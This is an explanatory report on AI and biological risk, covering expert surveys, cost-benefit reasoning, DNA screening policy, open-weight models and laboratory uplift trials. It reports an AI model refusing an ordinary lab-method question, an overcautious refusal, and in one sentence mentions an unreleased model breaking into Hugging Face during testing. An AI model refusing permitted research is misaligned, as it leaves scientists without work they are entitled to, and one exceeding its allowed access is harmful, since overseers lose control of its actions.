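People can support this without wanting to stop AI research in biology. Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, calls in the same post for "reasonable, prudent and targeted safeguards" and argues that they would protect the technology's benefits. Mueller compares the technology to nuclear energy, where careless early work led to accidents that set the industry back by decades. The example is awkward because many people think excessive caution held nuclear power back. SecureBio also licenses its tests to AI developers, so it has a financial interest in demand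 for them, though that doesn't make its results wrong.

Inglesby has recently emphasized outside review. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are "being reviewed for high-end national security risks". Outside review goes further than the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, which leave most decisions to the companies' executives.

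### What national security experts think

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of those who answered the question about biological weapons, 33% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop one. Another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years, and 12% thought it was unlikely ever to do so (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026).

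Bettelheim and Owens attributed the combined 70% to more than 100 experts, but only 25 people answered the optional section on chemical and biological weapons, so 70% represents about seventeen people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around 18 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. The institute recruited people through professional networks, all of them in the United States, and acknowledges that it probably attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue.

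The survey usefully records what some experienced people believe, but it doesn't measure the risk. Most of those who answered this part specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Meaningfully" could mean a small increase or a huge one, and respondents disagreed about whether AI's ability to design pathogens matters much when production is still difficult. At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised by the level of agreement, which was higher than in most of her conversations with people who build biological models or have wet-lab experience (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

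### When a precaution is worth its cost

The argument for precaution can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the yearly chance that AI leads to an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of that risk a precaution removes, and *C* the precaution's yearly cost. The precaution is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an epidemic would cost $10 trillion and a precaution costs $2 billion a year. Both figures are invented. The table shows how effective the precaution would have to be to justify its cost.

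| Yearly chance of an epidemic due to AI | Expected yearly loss | Share of the risk the precaution must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | 2% |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 20% |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | Not worth it even if it removes all the risk |

Biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2%, according to the summary of an interview, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*. At that level of risk, even a partly effective safeguard would easily be worth adopting. GovAI's estimate of the added risk from lone attackers, 0.85 percentage points a year, leads to nearly the same conclusion. But both figures rest on judgement, and an estimate a hundred times lower would reverse the conclusion.

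Assuming a larger loss does not solve this problem. If the worst case is human extinction, *L* can be so large that almost any precaution passes, whatever the values of *p* and *r*. An argument that depends on severity alone would also justify closing university biology departments, since they too teach people skills that could contribute to a catastrophe. Yet most people who could do harm don't want to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

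Supporters of strong precautions can reply that a doctorate takes years and involves close contact with supervisors and colleagues, while anyone can open a chatbot. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on who would use AI and how much it would help them, which are empirical questions. Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of five possible cases of biological misuse doesn't settle them. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic saw the cases as evidence of dual-use research linked to states of concern, not as a sign that attacks were imminent.

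Too much caution can also cause severe harm. A safeguard that delayed a vaccine during a natural pandemic could lead to many deaths, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that overreaching regulation could slow biomedical innovation. *C* therefore has to include lost research as well as the developer's expenses.

Years without an attack would be weak evidence that a precaution is unnecessary. The chance of ten years without an attack would be about 90% if the yearly risk were 1%, and about 99% if it were 0.1%. A decade without an attack would therefore do little to distinguish a serious risk from one ten times smaller.

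A precaution would look hard to justify if well-run trials found that models hardly helped people with realistic laboratory work, if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, or if the safeguard blocked a great deal of valuable research while stopping few dangerous requests. The same would be true if a less burdensome measure, such as better checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, reduced the risk by as much. Each precaution needs its own assessment, because securing a model's weights could be justified even if adding a classifier was not.

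In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi suggests deciding in advance what evidence should lead to what action (Panjabi, 2026). When bird flu infected two members of a family in Cambodia in 2023, his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger an emergency response. There was no sign of it, so he advised against alerting the president. For AI, one trigger he proposes is evidence that someone without advanced biological expertise has used a model to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgement. He thinks AI has not yet removed the physical barriers to making a weapon, and wants stronger checks while those barriers remain. Developers could also state in advance which trial results, or how much blocked research, would lead them to relax a safeguard.

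## The case that laboratory skill and materials are the main barrier

Panjabi wants stronger checks while physical barriers to making a weapon remain. Other researchers think those barriers, and the skill needed to get past them, matter far more than anything a chatbot can explain. They accept that AI could become dangerous in biology but think chatbots get disproportionate attention. In their view, governments would gain more by guarding laboratories and supplies and preparing for outbreaks.

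### Information that was already available

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public evidence on whether language models might help someone find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological models might help someone design something harmful. It concluded that neither kind of model posed an immediate risk.

Four studies examined language models. In the first, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers warned that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. No comparison group used the internet alone, so the exercise couldn't show what the chatbots added. RAND then made that comparison with 45 people and found no significant difference in the quality of the two groups' plans. OpenAI tested 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically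 significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish full statistics.

These results are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem, because small trials can easily miss a real improvement. The studies also used models from 2024 or earlier, well before GPT-5.5 outscored human experts on SecureBio's written questions. The claim that models offer little beyond a search engine therefore needs newer evidence.

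A second part of the argument depends less on which model is newest. Peppin and colleagues point out that information matters mostly at an early stage, and they knew of no study linking better access to information with success at later stages. Anyone forecasting AI-enabled attacks therefore has to assume that help with planning also makes the physical work more likely to succeed. In the four-stage example earlier, making the easiest stage certain barely raised the overall chance of success. If finding information is the easiest stage, even perfect help with it would change little. Researchers have since tested this more directly in laboratory trials.

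Peppin and colleagues also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. But if AI increased that number tenfold, some of the additional people might want to do harm.

They had similar doubts about biological models, which made basic errors, had little training data and required expert users. They knew of no case in which anyone had used one to cause real harm. Even so, they wanted regulators to focus on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. That advice is harder to follow now that AI agents can operate biological software for users.

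Some of the paper's authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which build language models and would bear the cost of new rules. Others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The paper calls it "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk.

Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, reports that Denmark's 2026 national assessment of biological threats found today's chatbots to be of little use to people without training and hands-on experience. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* suggests that public debate is more alarmed because the people who know the risks best mostly work in laboratories or government and don't write about them, while advocacy groups have an incentive to stress the worst case. Even if that is true, the groups could still be right, and the essay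 accepts that automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs.

### Why past weapons programmes struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that access to technology was rarely the main obstacle in past weapons programmes. They struggled more to build practical skill, coordinate different kinds of work and adapt written procedures to their own sites. Since the 1980s, she writes, people have expected one new technology after another to let untrained people make these weapons.

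In one Soviet case, an institute designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a production plant. The plant's staff were professionals with state support, but they could not make it work until some of the designers came to work with them. Reaching production took five years, partly because the process had to suit local conditions. The result also differed from the original.

Ouagrham-Gormley uses the case to argue that tacit knowledge is more than a collection of unwritten tips. Some of it is personal and partly unconscious, so an expert may not realise which habit made an experiment succeed. A team can also have knowledge that no single member has, which is lost when the team breaks up. Bakers in a restaurant, for example, might each write down everything they do and still leave out how they adjust to one another when it is busy. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, adds muscle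 memory and the senses, which people train by working with a mentor.

This directly counters Brent and McKelvey, who think that people can put much of this skill into words. It also explains why troubleshooting by chatbot may help less than expected, since a beginner can't tell good advice from bad, and even correct advice doesn't provide manual skill. Secrecy also makes it harder for covert groups to recruit experts, share problems and learn from mistakes.

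*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats skill as a greater barrier than materials. Living organisms change and respond to handling, so working with them takes long periods of trial and error. The article argues that if the work were simple, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded at it.

The history of biological weapons programmes is good evidence that instructions alone are not enough to make a weapon. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an AI model that can answer questions at every attempt, since no past programme had one. There have also been few programmes, and their aims and resources differed. A model might shorten the trial and error without removing it, but we can't tell by how much from a long record of failure that predates such models.

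### Defences that don't depend on the model

Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, and Arvind Narayanan have developed the policy side of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change the economy and society over decades and prefer defences suited to that pace. In a follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take more burdensome and less effective measures.

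Halving the chance of success at any one stage of an attack halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, whether that stage is planning or laboratory work. In practice, the defences differ in whom they cover. A classifier on Claude affects people who use Claude, while a check on laboratory supplies affects every buyer it covers, including those who learned from a textbook or a downloaded model.

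Public health measures also have the advantage of helping against natural outbreaks. In the earlier cost comparison, a $2 billion precaution against a 0.01% yearly risk from AI was not worth buying even if it removed the whole risk. If natural pandemics of the same size had a 2% yearly chance, the expected loss from them would be $200 billion a year, and a detection system at the same price would pay for itself by preventing 1% of that loss. Someone who thinks the AI risk is negligible could still support that system.

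Supporters of safeguards on models reply that these can be combined with other defences, such as controls on materials. If two independent defences each stop half of all attempts, only a quarter get through both. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures covering access to information and materials, as well as detection and deterrence. Guerra, the proposal's lead author, called for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches" (Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The Frontier Model Forum likewise lists "societal safeguards", such as supply-chain security, alongside those that developers build into their products.

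Safeguards on models may be useful as one layer of defence and still take too large a share of limited money and political attention. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* warns that rules based on worst cases can restrict useful medicine and produce costly, ineffective programmes. Ouagrham-Gormley would rather strengthen export controls and add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Inspections could disrupt a secret programme even if they found nothing, because past programmes stopped work or moved equipment when they expected a visit. This approach would do more against states and organised groups than against a lone attacker.

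### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, the supplier checks the sequence for links to dangerous pathogens or toxins and checks who the customer is. Edward You, who represented the FBI when the US government wrote its first screening guidance, published in 2010, says officials did much better at sequence checks than at judging intent (Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026)).

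That guidance was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers who screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

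NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main terms. People and institutions with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

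The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that also serves customers the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI also notes that a future administration could change the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding.

Experts interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy with reservations, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Endy considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that the policy applies only within the United States and that ordering DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

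Congress could extend screening to the whole market. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. In November, NTI urged Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

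In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with scientists, security experts and leaders of DNA manufacturers (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Their support is welcome, although a rule on DNA suppliers places very little burden on AI companies.

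Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes screening efforts outside the United States, in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The European Commission had included screening in a biotechnology measure by January 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the American market.

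Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, describes its goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, 28% of suppliers would still miss it, so screening would be a valuable obstacle but a poor defence on its own.

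One argument for safeguards on models is that a company can introduce them faster than a government can enforce rules. The American government will have taken about 29 months to get from the executive order to full enforcement, and only for federally funded buyers. Anthropic took about 20 months from first setting out its ASL-3 commitments in September 2023 to switching on the protections in May 2025. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* gives an example from cybersecurity, where Anthropic restricted early access to its Mythos model while governments were still unprepared. But a company can also remove its safeguards quickly, and its rivals don't have to adopt them.

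### Laboratory oversight and outbreak response

American oversight of laboratories is also incomplete. A Congressional Research Service report of July 2026 found no single federal law enforcing biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with listed pathogens and toxins (Legis1 (2026)). The same month, the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research. The director of the National Institutes of Health said the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)).

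If prevention fails, the damage depends on how early doctors notice an outbreak and how fast they can treat people. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* criticises American detection for often finding a disease only after it has spread. The report recommends more monitoring of wastewater and air, wider genetic testing of patient samples, and factories that can expand vaccine production quickly. AI could help combine the warning signs. Another writer, You, also wants AI's uses in defence to get at least as much attention as its dangers.

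RAND regards preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attacker has less reason to try if an outbreak would be short. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a national programme around this idea and adds attribution, or working out who was responsible. Deterrence may work on a government that fears retaliation, but is less likely to work on someone who doesn't care about being caught. Faster vaccines would limit the harm in either case.

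### Why accidents may deserve more attention

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that the debate has focused too much on deliberate misuse. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman expect AI to bring more people into biology and help them attempt more ambitious experiments. Most of that work will be useful, but more of it means more chances for something to go wrong.

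To use made-up numbers, if 100 experienced laboratories each had a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident, the expected number of accidents would be one a year. If 50 inexperienced laboratories with a 4% chance each then opened, the expected number would rise to three, even though the original laboratories were as careful as before.

Sudarshan and Hersman worry particularly about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the edge of the usual rules. This concern is compatible with the sceptics' case, because the same lack of practical skill that may stop an attacker from succeeding makes a well-meaning beginner more likely to have an accident. However, accidents are usually much less severe than the attacks that safety frameworks address, and the size of the problem depends on whether AI actually brings inexperienced people into work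 with dangerous materials.

GovAI proposes a shared register of AI-related accidents and near misses, as well as containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules on when to stop an experiment. It also wants insurers, investors and grant-makers to consider biosafety before they provide money. GovAI describes these measures as a foundation for other defences, not a substitute. Safety training and reporting can also expose unauthorised work, making some deliberate misuse harder to hide.

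GovAI would also require biosafety certificates or assurances from people who want access to the most capable biological features of AI models. A university could probably get a certificate easily. Hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories would find it harder, and those who can't qualify may use a downloadable model without this requirement.

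## The case for open access to AI models

A certificate like the one GovAI proposes has no effect on someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. Many researchers and developers think people should be free to do this, even with very capable models. They argue that open-weight models are useful to medicine and science in ways that hosted models are not, and that a few companies shouldn't control such an important technology. They generally accept that a future model could be too dangerous to release, but they want evidence of added risk before governments restrict a model.

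*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed academic case for open access. Its 25 authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, who prefer defences spread across society, and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which release or host open models. A few months later, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) took a similar position in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

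### Patient data, small budgets and special tasks

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep patients' records in the building. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models*, a study of breast cancer cases, used open models for this reason. Local operation removes one way for data to leak. *OpenMedEval*, which tested 172 open models on medical questions, overstates the case by calling local operation "a fundamental prerequisite for responsible medical AI deployment", since hospitals already store records with outside companies under contract.

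*Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* found that open models could match GPT-4 at extracting facts from pathology reports, with nearly perfect accuracy. The compressed versions that fit on an ordinary laptop were not yet good enough.

Even in rich countries, hospitals can be short of computing power. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested six small open models on French-language records from a Swiss hospital with limited computing resources, on tasks such as translating medical text. A clinic in a poorer country is likely to have less equipment, an unreliable internet connection and patients who speak a language that large developers neglect. Its staff, or a local university, could retrain an open model for that language.

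Retraining also helps with specialised tasks, and control over updates matters in medicine. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* cites an argument that open models have the best chance of approval as medical devices, partly because the hospital or manufacturer decides when to update the model.

These studies are good evidence for releasing small open models but weak evidence for releasing the most capable ones. The Swiss models had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. A rule that covered only models near the frontier would affect almost none of this work.

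The benefits of more capable open models are clearer in research. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) gave several models an ordinary question about a laboratory method. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models and the older Claude Opus 5 answered. Quick, an expert on the subject, wrote the question and scored the open models' answers between 60% and 85%, and Opus 5's at 75%. One question and one judge can't establish how the models compare in general, but the test shows why a biologist might want a model that no company can switch off or restrict.

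### Research that others can repeat and check

Companies regularly retire hosted models, and then nobody can repeat a study that used one. A laboratory that has downloaded a model's weights can run the same model ten years later. But weights alone don't make everything reproducible. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, researchers may also need the training data, for example to check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test, and most developers of open models don't publish it.

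Independent safety research often requires access to a model's weights. Researchers can do little work on a model's internal workings through a chat window, and auditors with the weights can check a developer's claims for themselves. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient for the most thorough testing. It also warned that experiments on open models can reveal new ways to attack closed ones.

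A developer could get some of these benefits by giving the weights only to selected auditors. That would keep most people from obtaining the model, but it would also let the developer choose who scrutinizes it.

### Power in a few companies' hands

The developer of a closed AI model decides for all users what the model should refuse to do. Kapoor and colleagues object to a single company having so much influence over how people get information. In biology, this means that executives at a few companies determine which questions scientists can ask the best models. An open model lets a university set its own rules, but it also lets anyone else do the same.

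The argument for open access became prominent in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, prompted companies to defend open models publicly. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies' letter, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral. It argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, extends the argument to governments and presents open models as a tool for activists under authoritarian rule.

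Open weights spread power less than these statements suggest. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and they doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration among chip makers and computing providers. People who use an open model still depend on some company to pay for the next one and give it away.

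The companies also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed models, and critics accuse it of trying to protect that business.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of an open model's marginal risk into six steps. Suppose a museum has built a model that can imitate anyone's handwriting from a single page, so that it can fill the gaps in damaged letters. If the museum releases the model, pupils could use it to forge notes from their parents.

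| Step | What to establish | The handwriting model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Pupils who forge notes to miss school |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens already | Pupils forge 200 notes a year by hand |
| Existing defences | What stops it now | The school telephones parents and catches half |
| Added risk | What the open model changes | Pupils forge 240 notes a year |
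| Ease of defence | What better defences could do | An online form for parents would stop nine in ten |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer depends on | Parents answer the telephone, and pupils don't learn their passwords |

Releasing the model openly raises the number of forged notes that succeed each year from 100 to 120. But suppose pupils can already use a hosted handwriting tool with a filter that is easy to fool, and it has raised the number of forgeries to 220, of which 110 succeed. The open release then raises the number that succeed only from 110 to 120.

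Better defences change the answer again. If schools used the online form, 20 forgeries would succeed without any AI and 24 with the open model, so the model would add four. The museum might sensibly wait until schools had introduced the form. The test can't determine whether restoring old letters is worth four missed days of school. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers.

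The test doesn't always favour openness. When applied to fake sexual images of real people, it showed that open models had added considerable risk that was hard to defend against. The added risk from automated searches for software flaws was judged to be low in early 2024, but that was long before one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so the judgement needs revisiting.

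Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, and considered six incomplete. The biology study, a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, described the threat clearly and covered existing defences in part, but got no credit for the other four steps. For example, it didn't compare the model with information already on the internet. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase it.

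### What the US government concluded in 2024

President Biden requested NTIA's report in an executive order of October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments. NTIA adopted a strict version of marginal risk, under which a risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already available to download. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

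NTIA wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, offered more help with making a biological weapon than information on the internet did. It also thought that information might not be the main barrier to making one.

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions on open weights were justified, or that they never would be. It advised the government not to impose restrictions then, but to monitor the risks and be ready to act. Its view of biological risk depended partly on the lack of uplift, so good evidence of uplift from newer models would weaken the case for openness by the agency's own reasoning.

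NTIA also observed that American restrictions would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. This point has become more important. All four open models that Constantinides and Quick tested in September 2026 came from Chinese companies.

### Releases that nobody can undo

Companies can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and restricting who may download them doesn't reliably stop them from spreading. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights quickly leaked. Permanent access lets scientists repeat old experiments, but it also lets attackers keep using a model after its dangers become clear. Waiting therefore has value, because release is irreversible and a developer can still choose it later.

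Supporters of openness reply that developers can release a model in stages. This works only if problems appear before the last stage. OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019 and found no evidence of misuse during that time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, gives a more recent example. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

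Tse and colleagues, whose company gives its models away, also concede that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't monitor users or stop them from removing safeguards.

### Late evidence and small steps

The marginal-risk test needs evidence that may not exist until a model is already public, as NTIA admitted about its own approach. Closed models may give advance warning, since open models have tended to match them within months or years. However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that this gap has narrowed considerably, which leaves less time to act on the warning. Developers can also retrain a copy of a model for harmful tasks before release to see what an attacker could make it do.

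Much of the disagreement is about which side has to provide evidence. That side loses when there is little evidence either way. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that a release would add risk before governments intervene, while Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to show that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold.

Another objection is that many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model raises the risk 5% above the level set by the previous one. Each release looks acceptable, but after fifteen of them the risk has doubled. NTIA's comparison with models already available would not capture this cumulative increase, whereas a fixed baseline, like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, would show it.

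Yet blocking the fifteenth model would prevent only the final 5% increase. The increase from one model therefore shows what blocking its release would achieve, but the total is a better guide to how much governments should spend on vaccines and screening. Because every developer can call its own contribution small, the total may keep rising unless developers or governments agree on a limit. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend, but models that people already have can't be recalled after a review.

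### Whether openness helps defenders in biology

The July 2026 letter argues that open models strengthen defenders as well as attackers. Its main example is cybersecurity, where many teams can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. It doesn't discuss biological weapons. Anthropic replied that biology may favour the attacker, because defending against a new pathogen would take years even in the best case. This is a serious problem for the letter's argument, because a software company can release a fix overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before patients can receive it. Open models might speed up vaccine research without doing much to shorten trials or manufacturing.

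Even so, the two sides are closer than they appear in the argument over the letter. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such a rule would probably not apply to the small models that hospitals use, and Tse and colleagues also support testing before release. The harder question is how much evidence of danger should be enough to stop a release. The letter favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Supporters of strong precautions think such protections would come too late in biology.

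## Does AI help people do biological work?

NTIA based its 2024 advice on open models partly on a lack of uplift, but most of the evidence on uplift is newer. In controlled trials, people with AI models have done far better on difficult computer-based biology problems than people with only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial, people with AI models were no more likely to finish the main work, but that trial used models from mid-2025.

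### The first trials

The trials of written planning that RAND and OpenAI published in early 2024 found no statistically significant uplift. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. OpenAI's participants scored slightly higher for accuracy with GPT-4, by an average of 0.88 points out of ten among people with biology doctorates and 0.25 among students. With about 25 people in each group, differences like these could easily be due to chance.

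Written plans also don't show whether people can do the laboratory work. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If four people have a model and four don't, the result is statistically significant only if all four with the model succeed and all four without it fail. Three successes with the model and none without it would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

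Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, described a pilot of similar size at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten staff members who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a common three-day exercise, chosen to be safe for beginners. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model finished, compared with one person without it. After a second attempt the totals were four and two. (The paper gives the last figure as three, but the individual results it describes add up to two.)

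If the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also gave hints to people who were stuck, so it isn't clear what anyone could have done alone.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early runs, they used a version of ChatGPT with video and speech, which often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but users complained that sifting through its long answers slowed them down.

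### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were closer to the people with basic training described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds than to the general public.

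A randomized trial assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Three of the tasks represented the central laboratory work of producing a virus, without using a dangerous one. The main outcome was the number of people who completed all three.

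The design was careful. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model, and the researchers had registered their main question in advance. The models ran without classifiers, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the outcome.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
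| Learned to grow cells | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Learned to grow cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (63%) | 51 of 64 (80%) | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Very few people in either group completed the three core tasks. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. If the models made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the second row would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The gap among regular attenders is significant, but researchers who make several comparisons should expect an occasional significant result by chance.

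People with models also learned to grow cells about six days sooner than people without them. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Participants who got further might have finished in twelve weeks, but the trial lasted only eight.

### What an interval that includes 1 means

So few people completed the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62, more than double, so it includes the possibility that AI made no difference.

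Because the interval includes 1, the trial doesn't establish whether the models helped. Under the assumptions of the analysis, there is about an 85% chance that the true ratio is above 1. The interval is better evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold improvement. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise reports that the main result gives the organisation "some confidence there was not a large effect".

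The practical importance of a ratio depends on the baseline success rate. If half of a group would succeed anyway, a ratio of 1.42 raises the share to 71%. If only 2% would, it raises the share to 2.8%, or about eight more successes per thousand people who try.

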